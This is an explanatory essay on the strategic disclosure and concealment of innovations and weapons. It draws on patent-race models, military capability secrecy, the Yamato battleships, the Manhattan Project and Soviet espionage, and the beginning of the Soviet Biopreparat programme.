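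Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, asked when a leader should make such an announcement to a follower that is considering research. The follower may drop its project for fear of infringing the patent, but it may also conclude that the project is likely to succeed. It learns more about its chances of success when its research is closer to the leader's. Their model predicts that leaders will stay silent when the two firms' research is very similar, even where the market would otherwise favour an announcement.

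The announcement also affects competition between the firms' existing products. Suppose the leader's invention lowers its costs. If firms compete on price, a follower that hears of the invention expects the leader to charge less and cuts its own prices, which hurts the leader. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the follower expects the leader to produce more and cuts its own output, which helps the leader. Economists call the first case strategic complements and the second strategic substitutes. The usual advice is to conceal the invention in the first case and disclose it in the second.

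*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh, 2022), an earlier version of the project, gives a condition that weighs any short-run loss from announcing a breakthrough against the value of deterring the follower. Suppose the follower's research has an even chance of success, and success would give it a 60 percent chance of avoiding a licence fee. In the model, the fee is half the profit that the leader would earn as the only firm with the technology. Deterring the follower is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent of that profit. The leader should announce if its short-run loss would be smaller than that.

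To test the theory, Angenendt and colleagues searched American press releases from 2020 and classified 2,240 results by hand, of which 130 announced patent applications. They used company sales figures to estimate whether extra sales become more or less profitable for a firm when its rivals sell more. In industries where extra sales become less profitable (strategic substitutes), 703 listed firms made 107 announcements, or 15 for every hundred firms. In industries where they become more profitable (strategic complements), 363 firms made 20, or between five and six for every hundred. Relative to the number of patent documents in each group, firms in the first group made about nine times as many announcements.

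The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, and Angenendt and Ganglmair's 2025 paper also reports support for its main predictions. But the 2022 figures are preliminary raw counts from a single year, and the two groups of industries may differ in many other ways, including how much their firms rely on publicity. Announcements were rare in both groups, and much of the silence probably was not strategic. Angenendt and colleagues cite evidence that inventors get little value from keeping their applications secret.

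*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) used data on individual clinical trials to study how drug companies react when a competitor discloses interim success. It started from the idea that such news could either deter or encourage a firm, depending on how strong the competitor is in the race. It found that some of these disclosures did deter firms from investing in the same therapeutic area. Cockburn and Henderson had found only a weak link between rivals' spending in the same industry, but they studied responses to rivals' investment, not to announcements of success.

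### Thieves, armies and mistaken rivals

In most of these models, rivals get the leader's knowledge only when the leader discloses it, but a real rival may steal it. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a firm that can't complete a step and can spy on one that has. In this setting, larger rewards for winning can harm innovation, and so can more efficient experimentation. This complicates Kim and Poggi's result about large prizes. A large prize gives the leader a reason to hide its breakthrough, but it also gives the rival a reason to look for it. A rival that steals the method also learns about the lead.

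The models also leave out war. A firm that is losing a patent race can work harder or quit, but it can't attack its rival. A state that learns of a rival's lead might attack before the lead grows, which could harm the leader far more than a faster race would. Or it might back down in a dispute that it would have pursued if it had thought the two sides were equal.

The leader in these models usually faces one rival, but a real announcement reaches every rival, as well as investors, regulators and possible recruits. The same news might lead a confident rival with high costs to quit and a doubtful rival with low costs to join the race.

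Finally, the models assume that each firm knows its own position, but researchers sometimes think they have solved a problem when they haven't. In the simple version of Grossman and Shapiro's race, a firm that is a step behind should cut its effort when it learns that it is behind. But if it wrongly believes it has completed the first step, it will think the leader has only just drawn level, and will raise its effort by more than three-quarters.

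## When do states hide a military capability rather than show it?

A state that hides a weapon can't use it to deter anyone, but showing the weapon gives enemies time to prepare for it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, summarizing American policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

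The choice is hardest for what Green and Long call clandestine capabilities. These rely on a weakness the enemy hasn't noticed, such as a flaw in its software, and may be worthless once the enemy fixes it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. One example is an alleged American ability to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. North Korea might not believe the United States if it only claimed to have this ability, but if the United States proved it, North Korea could look for the weakness and repair it.

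### Which capabilities are safe to show

In the patent races, a laggard that heard of a lead could work harder, change its method or quit. A military rival can also try to make the leader's invention useless. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that whether a state shows a capability depends largely on how easily it could replace the capability and how well the rival could counter it. A state should hide a capability that it can't replace and that the rival could quickly counter. It can risk showing one that has substitutes and that the rival would need years to counter. For other combinations, either choice could make sense.

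In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. But in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. Green and Long infer the American motives in both cases from the circumstances.

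Long's main case, which he explained on the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), is the American effort to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, the tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials also thought the Soviet Union could soon counter the tracking, so they kept it secret. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy man, told the Soviets about it, though the public still didn't know. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviets had long preferred to fight defensively, so the spy ring may not explain the whole change.

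By the 1980s, the United States had recovered much of the ability and no longer thought the Soviets could easily build quiet submarines. Its admirals began discussing the subject openly in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the purpose was to produce what amounts to the discouragement effect, by showing the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convincing them that it was too high to climb.

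Long thinks the US Navy's strategy was fairly effective, but there is little direct evidence from the Soviet side. An interviewee in the Center for International Maritime Security's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* knew of no thorough study of Soviet archives that would settle whether the strategy deterred anyone. The interviewee also feared that it would make a war more likely to escalate, and thought the Soviets already knew what the navy planned to do.

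Whether a state reveals a capability also depends on timing. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the enemy back down, but the enemy can repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Long therefore expects revealing a capability to be most useful in a prolonged peacetime competition, when it can influence what the rival builds.

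A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. This helps protect the technology from theft, but doesn't keep rivals from being alarmed. Green and Long think the United States did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked while apparently feeding them misleading technical details. In 1988, the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft. Holmes suggests that the owner of an anti-ship missile could likewise demonstrate its range while keeping the technical data secret.

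Revealing a weapon can also make a rival waste money. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a competitor may spend heavily on defences against a weapon it only partly understands. Secrecy also has drawbacks, even in war. Holmes warns that forces may use a weapon badly if they have never been able to practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long write that even in classified war games, many players lack access to some of the secret programmes. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to take their effects on trust.

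### Saving a secret and pretending to be weak

A state often can't use a secret advantage without exposing it. For instance, an army that acts on a decoded message may lead the enemy to change its code. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a state should take that risk and when it should save the secret for something more important.

A state has less reason to save a secret capability if the secret is unlikely to last. Suppose the capability works only once, and one opportunity to use it comes up each year, with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the enemy will fix the weakness it exploits anyway, the state should wait for an opportunity worth at least 63. If that chance is 50 percent, it should accept any opportunity worth at least 27.

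This makes a rival's past behaviour a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes are high. A government that has predicted its opponent correctly on minor matters may trust its judgment just when the opponent has a reason to deceive it. Axelrod warns of this overconfidence and adds that better means of observation may increase the potential for surprise. One likely reason is that people who observe more also trust their observations more, which a deceiver can exploit.

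A strong state may also pretend to be weak. In most models of international crises, a strong state tries to prove its strength to get a better deal. But Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that if war breaks out anyway, the state would rather fight an enemy that underestimates it. Suppose a peaceful concession is worth 80 to the strong state, a war against a surprised enemy 50 and a war against a prepared enemy 20. If hiding its strength will certainly lead to war, the state should show its strength only if showing it has at least an even chance of winning the concession.

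Slantchev's motivating example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American officials consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions and studied the Chinese press, and concluded that China would not intervene. In late November, according to Slantchev, they estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when more than 300,000 troops were there. The strategist Thomas Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because an army that nobody has noticed can't deter an advance. The secrecy makes sense if China's leaders expected the Americans to keep advancing whatever they saw, because showing the troops would then only have given up the advantage of surprise.

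### The Yamato and the Musashi

Japan had to keep its giant battleships secret through years of peace, while the United States still had time to build a response, whereas China hid troops for a war that was already under way. Treaties had limited battleships to 35,000 tons since 1922 and allowed Japan a smaller fleet than the United States. In 1934, Japan announced that it would leave the system when the treaties expired at the end of 1936. The navy minister told parliament in secret that freedom to choose its own designs would give Japan "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality", in the translation reproduced by NavWeaps. The ships displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaties' measure, which excludes fuel.

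Britain and the United States tried to keep Japan within limits without knowing what it was designing. A 1936 treaty that Japan did not sign had an escalator clause that let its members build bigger ships if an outsider did. In 1937, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to ask Japan to accept a 14-inch limit on guns and do nothing that would make others invoke the clause. Japan refused. A Tokyo correspondent reported in the Otago Daily Times' *GUN CALIBRES* (1937) that Japan's navy was no more willing than before to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

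The Japanese navy banned photography at the yards. It put a roof over part of a building slip and hung a gigantic rope curtain, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), and at Nagasaki it used a 400-ton camouflage net. Foreign attachés in Tokyo still knew very large ships were under construction. The British, French and Germans guessed 45,000 tons, and the Italian guessed 46,000 or more. They were further off about the guns. The Soviet attaché thought Japan couldn't machine an 18-inch gun without importing equipment, and the Italian thought an 18-inch gun had failed in testing.

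On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about the reports. According to the text quoted on ibiblio, an online library, they would treat the reports as authentic unless Japan explicitly assured them otherwise. A week later, Japan declined to give the information. This resembles the unravelling described earlier, in which a rival assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. According to *DETAILS REFUSED*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, officials in Washington saw the refusal as a direct challenge to an unlimited building race.

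On 8 March 1938, Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. But he wrote that Japan's refusal to provide information itself affected American security, and he wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of American battleships. President Roosevelt marked the telegram "OK". On 30 June, the three governments signed a protocol raising the size limit to 45,000 tons. The United States then built its Iowa class up to that limit, with 16-inch guns.

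Secrecy about the Yamato class didn't prevent an American reply, and Japan's refusal to answer even helped justify one. Secrecy may have kept the reply smaller, because the Americans were preparing to fight ships of about 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. It is uncertain whether the truth would have changed their designs. A contributor to the forum thread *USN WWII Battleships characteristics if true IJN Yamato Class details were known* argues that the Americans would have needed to know by about 1940, since designing a ship around a new gun would have taken even longer. In July 1943, months after Pacific Fleet intelligence had the size of the Japanese guns almost right, the navy cancelled the Montana class, its planned successors to the Iowas. The cancellation is weak evidence of how the navy would have reacted to the truth in 1938, because by 1943 aircraft carriers had become more important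 than battleships, and naval intelligence in Washington still didn't believe Japan had the bigger guns.

Japan's aims must also be partly inferred. The minister's testimony confirms that Japan was counting on better ships to make up for having fewer, and Japanese planners hoped that the Panama Canal would discourage the United States from copying the *Yamato*, which was too wide for the canal's locks. Delaying an American reply was therefore a likely aim of the secrecy before the war. But the Japanese navy was still using the false name for the guns in October 1943, when the United States was already at war and building as fast as it could. By then secrecy could hardly prevent an American buildup, though it could preserve surprise in battle.

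Any delay Japan gained did it little good. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, found that the Americans misjudged Japanese technology but accurately assessed Japan's weak industrial and strategic position. The assessment of Japan's position mattered far more because the Americans planned a long war of attrition. American aircraft sank the *Musashi* in October 1944 and the *Yamato* in April 1945. Revealing the guns might even have served Japan better if the United States had then used steel and dockyard time for bigger battleships instead of carriers.

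### When suspicion leads to an attack

Hull had no proof that Japan was building oversized ships, but he still thought the United States had to respond, and he chose to build ships. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a state in this position may go to war instead.

In one model, a state could quickly become much stronger by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists.

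Suppose building a weapon costs a state 30. If it succeeds, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. The rival has a 20 percent chance of detecting the programme and can stop it by attacking, in which case the attacker loses 20 and the victim loses 100. The state would build if the rival attacked only after detecting the programme, but not if the rival always attacked, in which case the attack would be wasted.

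In equilibrium, the state builds 24 percent of the time, and a rival that has detected nothing attacks half the time. Four out of five of those attacks hit a state that wasn't building. If attacking took only 10 off the rival's payoff, nine out of ten would hit one that wasn't. If the chance of detection were above 35 percent, the state would never build and the rival would never attack.

A leader that hides its progress to avoid alarming a rival may therefore provoke an attack, because the rival may suspect a bigger lead than there is. This risk doesn't arise in the patent races. How serious it is depends on how dangerous an attack would be for the attacker. Few laggards would invade a nuclear power to stop a weapons programme, but sabotage is less dangerous, and some strategists have proposed threatening it against AI projects.

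Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The case fits their prediction that a powerful state may attack on suspicion. It gives weaker support to the idea that openness brings peace, because Iraq had let United Nations inspectors return in late 2002 and they had found no revived nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake argued in 2010 that leaders on both sides misread the evidence in ways that rational bargaining models leave out. If he is right, more information might not have stopped the war.

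*Peaceful Uncertainty* challenges a wider group of models, in which states foresee shifts in power and fight because a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. In practice, governments have to estimate such shifts from past and present capabilities. In the paper's model, which includes this uncertainty, war still happens for the same reason but less often than earlier models predict. Uncertainty about a rival's future strength can apparently make a state less willing to attack, as well as more suspicious.

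An innocent state cannot always remove suspicion by allowing inspections. *Dual Use Deception* explains that some technologies are so closely tied to the rest of a country's military and economy that proving the absence of a forbidden programme would expose other secrets to spies. An innocent state may therefore refuse inspection and give the same reason as a state that is building the weapon.

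## What did the secrecy of the Manhattan Project do to German and Soviet efforts?

Between 1942 and 1945, the United States, with British help, spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project while trying to hide it from Germany and the Soviet Union. German scientists found out very little. They never came close to building a bomb, though mostly for reasons other than American secrecy. Soviet spies found out a great deal, but the Soviet government made an all-out effort only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. The open use of the bomb did more to raise Soviet effort than what the spies had learned.

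### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

Physicists began the secrecy before there was a government project. In January 1939, news reached New York that scientists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each splitting nucleus released neutrons that split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about this possibility since 1933, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Germany. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered it prudent to play the idea down.

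In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he expected to be looking for the neutrons, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team published its discovery of the neutrons in March.

Fermi and Szilard's groups had also found the neutrons released by fission. Germany had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his paper. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay publishing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr and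 a rival group in Washington.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone else would stay silent, especially since an American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had beaten him to his discovery. His refusal ended the plan, which needed every leading laboratory to take part.

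On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting a warning to the British government, two letters to German ministries, and perhaps similar letters in the Soviet Union. In this case, news that a chain reaction might be feasible raised effort in several countries at once. The chemist Paul Harteck, who sent one of the German letters, could use the discovery to ask for money. He explained after the war that "there was no support for scientific research in those days" (Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*).

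American physicists succeeded in censoring their own work in June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists held back the sensitive ones without government involvement.

One important paper had already been published that month, a report in the *Physical Review* by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on what happens to uranium that absorbs a neutron. By July or August, German scientists had learned from it that a reactor would produce element 94, later called plutonium. Plutonium offered an easier route to a bomb, because chemists could separate it from uranium, whereas separating uranium-235 would take enormous factories. Popp and de Klerk found that the Germans did no work on plutonium, partly because they had no working cyclotron, the machine they would have needed to make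 samples. Since the Germans didn't use one of the most valuable secrets in the field, it is doubtful that learning a few more would have changed much.

### The secret about graphite

The secret most likely to have mattered concerned graphite. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, took Szilard's side.

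Weart suggests that publishing this figure for graphite's neutron absorption might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, and the Germans gave up on graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020) likewise describes how this made them dependent on heavy water from occupied Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos kept interrupting.

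*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, which measure how strongly a material absorbs neutrons.

| Material | Wartime figure | Modern figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
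| German Siemens graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Graphite for the first American reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe was roughly right about the graphite he had but badly wrong about pure carbon, because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He had estimated the impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash, not knowing that much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi's group ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of him.

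The Germans found their mistake a few months later, when Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron. An army review acknowledged this in February 1942 but still rejected graphite because it was "practically impossible" to make carbon any purer. American companies solved the problem with unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and German steelmakers needed all the coke they could get.

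Publishing Fermi's figure could therefore have alerted Bothe that the fault lay in his sample, some months before Hanle detected the boron. Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. Fermi's figure would also have confirmed a prediction by Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, who had put the absorption of pure carbon at 3 millibarns in 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi's figure was right by luck, since his method had errors of its own and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. Publication would not have given Germany better coke.

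Popp and de Klerk disagree about the coke. They cite letters from 1947 in which Siemens said it could have made purer graphite, and a 1980 analysis that found a larger reactor would have worked with the graphite available. Park and colleagues reply that Siemens was probably thinking of a heating process that doesn't remove boron, and that such a reactor would have been impractically big. Even if Popp and de Klerk are right, secrecy doesn't become more important, because they think the German scientists avoided success on purpose, to avoid interesting the Nazi leadership in a bomb. Scientists with that aim would hardly have changed course because of an American paper. The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect, from experiments the scientists could have done but didn't.

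### Germany's decision in 1942

By December 1941, the German army was in trouble outside Moscow, and its weapons office decided to concentrate on projects that could produce results within about nine months. After a review in February 1942, it handed the uranium work back to civilian research bodies. In June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the scientists and concluded that they could not build a bomb during the war. Popp and de Klerk put the project's staff at fewer than 100 and its cost from 1939 to 1945 at about 10 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. Germany spent 2 billion Reichsmarks on rockets.

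American secrecy can't explain these decisions, because the Americans had hardly any lead to hide yet. The US Army took over the American bomb project only that summer, and Fermi's reactor first ran in December. Secrecy could matter only afterwards, if it kept German leaders from reconsidering. Speer had given up on a bomb mainly because it would take too long, so they might have reconsidered if they had known that the Americans expected to finish one in time to use it. However, Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists increasingly worried about an American bomb anyway. By 1943, Germany was also short of materials and workers and under heavy bombing, so secrecy prevented at most a late and poorly supplied crash programme.

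The secrecy did hide from German scientists how far ahead the Americans were. In August 1945, the British were holding Heisenberg and nine other German scientists in a country house with hidden microphones. When the group heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

German secrecy affected the Americans more than American secrecy affected the Germans. The German government had stopped publication on fission in the autumn of 1939, and the refugee physicists in America knew how able their former colleagues were. Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. The American scientists were racing a programme that the German army had already scaled down. So a laggard's secrecy can also cause alarm, because the leader doesn't know it is ahead. Better information may not have slowed the Americans, though. An American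 intelligence mission found evidence in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and the Manhattan Project carried on through Germany's surrender.

### What the Soviet Union learned from silence and from spies

Soviet work on nuclear physics largely stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own, wanted to restart it. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing new papers on fission and concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were building a bomb. His colleagues and lower officials ignored him, so he wrote to Stalin. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, dates the letter to mid-1942, while a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates it to April of that year.

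American physicists had published so much in 1939 that their abrupt stop was conspicuous. Flerov could tell from the silence that the Americans had something to hide but not how far ahead they were, so he could infer less than the unravelling argument suggests. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to make the field look normal.

Neither Shamberg nor the review treats Flerov's letter as decisive. The silence may have done more damage through Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical espionage for Soviet foreign intelligence. He noticed the same gap in the journals and told his officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the uranium research was being done.

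A spy passed Moscow a British government committee's report that a bomb was feasible. In March 1942, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, showed Stalin the intelligence from Britain. Stalin had dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to divert scarce resources from the war, and Beria suspected the same. Stalin nevertheless signed an order to resume work on uranium in September 1942, when the Germans were at Stalingrad. A decision in February 1943 set up the bomb project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

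American secrecy failed to stop Soviet espionage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites an estimate that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. This included methods of separating uranium-235 and the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium to start a chain reaction. The most important sources were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory. The secrecy was also meant to keep Congress from interfering, which the project's managers considered a higher priority than stopping spies.

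Yet the Soviet programme stayed small. In April 1944, Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The Soviet government had set a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year, while Fermi's first reactor alone had used about 50 tonnes of uranium. In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that scientific and engineering effort abroad was being concentrated on a scale never seen before, and called the state of the Soviet work "completely unsatisfactory". He knew more about the American lead than almost anyone in the Soviet Union, but he still couldn't get the resources to respond to it.

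### Why Hiroshima moved Stalin more than his spies had

On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to Shamberg, Soviet intelligence had already told Stalin about the first test. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, and on 20 August Stalin signed decree number 9887. The decree put Beria in charge of a special committee that could give orders to every ministry. It also created a new agency to run the laboratories and factories, and Kurchatov could now have anything he asked for.

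The Soviet Union started with few nuclear physicists. Chernyshev (2025), who works at Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory, counts about 140 in the country's main institutes at the end of 1945. By 1949, new university departments were producing 760 specialists a year. The government offered a million roubles and the title of Hero of Socialist Labour to the leader of any group that developed a way to make plutonium. Prisoners dug uranium and built reactor buildings. There is no reliable figure for total spending, but Holloway's book cites an American intelligence estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the programme by 1950, most of them in mining. The first Soviet reactor ran in December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and the first bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

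Part of the explanation is that Stalin didn't fully trust his spies. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a bomb can be built. It puts the chance of receiving a report of a serious foreign bomb project at 90 percent if the bomb is possible and 45 percent if it isn't, since the report might be planted or the foreigners might be mistaken. One such report raises its estimate to 33 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 50 percent. Seeing a bomb destroy a city raises it to 100 percent. Even after Hiroshima, Kurchatov's deputy Yulii Khariton and his colleagues checked everything Fuchs had sent, in case it was unreliable.

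Soviet intelligence about the Manhattan Project was also hard to act on while it stayed secret. When Stalin consulted scientists in 1942, nobody told them about the intelligence, and Kurchatov was not allowed to share it with his colleagues. A large programme needed thousands of engineers and officials, who could hardly give it priority before the bombing of Hiroshima made the threat public.

The use of the bomb in August 1945 also gave Stalin a new reason to want one. According to the review, Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect war soon but feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the peace settlement. Now that the bomb was more than a possible weapon, it could affect every negotiation with American diplomats, even if they didn't mention it.

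The end of the war with Germany also mattered, because it freed people and factories that Stalin could not have spared in 1943. But Germany surrendered in May, and the decree came two weeks after Hiroshima, so the bomb probably decided the timing. Chernyshev adds that an earlier decision would hardly have produced a Soviet bomb much sooner, because the country lacked uranium. If so, secrecy before 1945 gained the United States less time than the jump in Soviet effort suggests. Still, an alarmed Soviet government could have started looking for uranium earlier, rather than waiting until after the war to search on a large scale.

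### The argument over telling the Soviets

Some people who knew about the project wanted to tell Stalin. In 1944, Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, without giving technical details, before the bomb was ready. He argued that the Soviets would find out anyway, and that an early approach might make it possible to agree on international control. If they found out from the bomb's use, he thought, they would conclude that their allies had been preparing to threaten them. Churchill was hostile, and in September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

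At the end of 1944 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told Roosevelt that the Soviets were spying on the project, but that the United States should tell them nothing until it was sure of getting something in return. That is reasonable for a technological leader that plans to bargain, since it can't trade information it has already given away. In May 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, objected to telling Stalin about the project even in general terms, because Stalin would ask to become a partner in it. In September, after the bomb had become public, Stimson advised Truman to approach the Soviets directly about controlling it. He feared that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would permanently embitter relations. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, opposed him because he did not trust the Soviets to keep an agreement.

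The Franck Report contains the clearest discussion of using secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote it in June 1945. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and preferred to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. They thought secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science in 1940. But if there was no prospect of international control, they saw a case for not revealing the bomb at all, because other countries would then enter the race reluctantly, "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'".

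One objection in the report was that other governments might already know about the American work, in which case silence would only add to their mistrust. Another objection was that without a demonstration, the American public might not pay for further research, so the United States would waste the time it had gained. A panel of senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use, although it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work beforehand.

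Later events support both the Franck group's case for silence and the group's main objection to that case. The race sped up sharply once everyone knew that the bomb worked. But Stalin had known about the project for years, so telling him in 1944 would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill thought. It might not have won much trust either. When the United States proposed international control after the war, Stalin suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent.

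After Hiroshima made the bomb public, officials had to decide how much to say about it. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing, the government released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. The history, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, even described the physicists' attempt to stop publication in 1939. Supporters of the release argued that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets could easily find out most of what the report contained. General Groves also wanted a clear line between what people could and couldn't discuss, because otherwise journalists and tens of thousands of former employees would reveal information piecemeal.

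Critics answered that a general outline was valuable even without the details. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thinks they were "more right than wrong". The Smyth Report showed how much effort each part of the work had taken and contained hints about which methods had succeeded. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and as a textbook for engineers new to nuclear work. Spies filled in some of what Smyth had left out. In 1946, a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies in Russian and sold them for five roubles each.

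## Did hiding Biopreparat keep the United States from responding?

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union secretly led the United States in biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government greatly expanded its own programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and drugs. This secrecy kept the United States from learning the size of the programme until 1989. But it probably wasn't the reason the United States didn't build biological weapons again, because it still didn't build them after finding out.

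### Weapons work under a civilian name

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces this work through Central Committee papers, declassified American and British documents, and interviews with Soviet scientists. In the early 1970s, the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that new methods of altering genes could produce better weapons. Military money would also help Soviet biology recover from the decades in which the government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics.

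The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Its first head was an army general, and it grew to include dozens of institutes and factories, some of which really did make medicines. Scientists at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria, and those at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was kept ready to produce anthrax by the ton in wartime. The military also had its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat.

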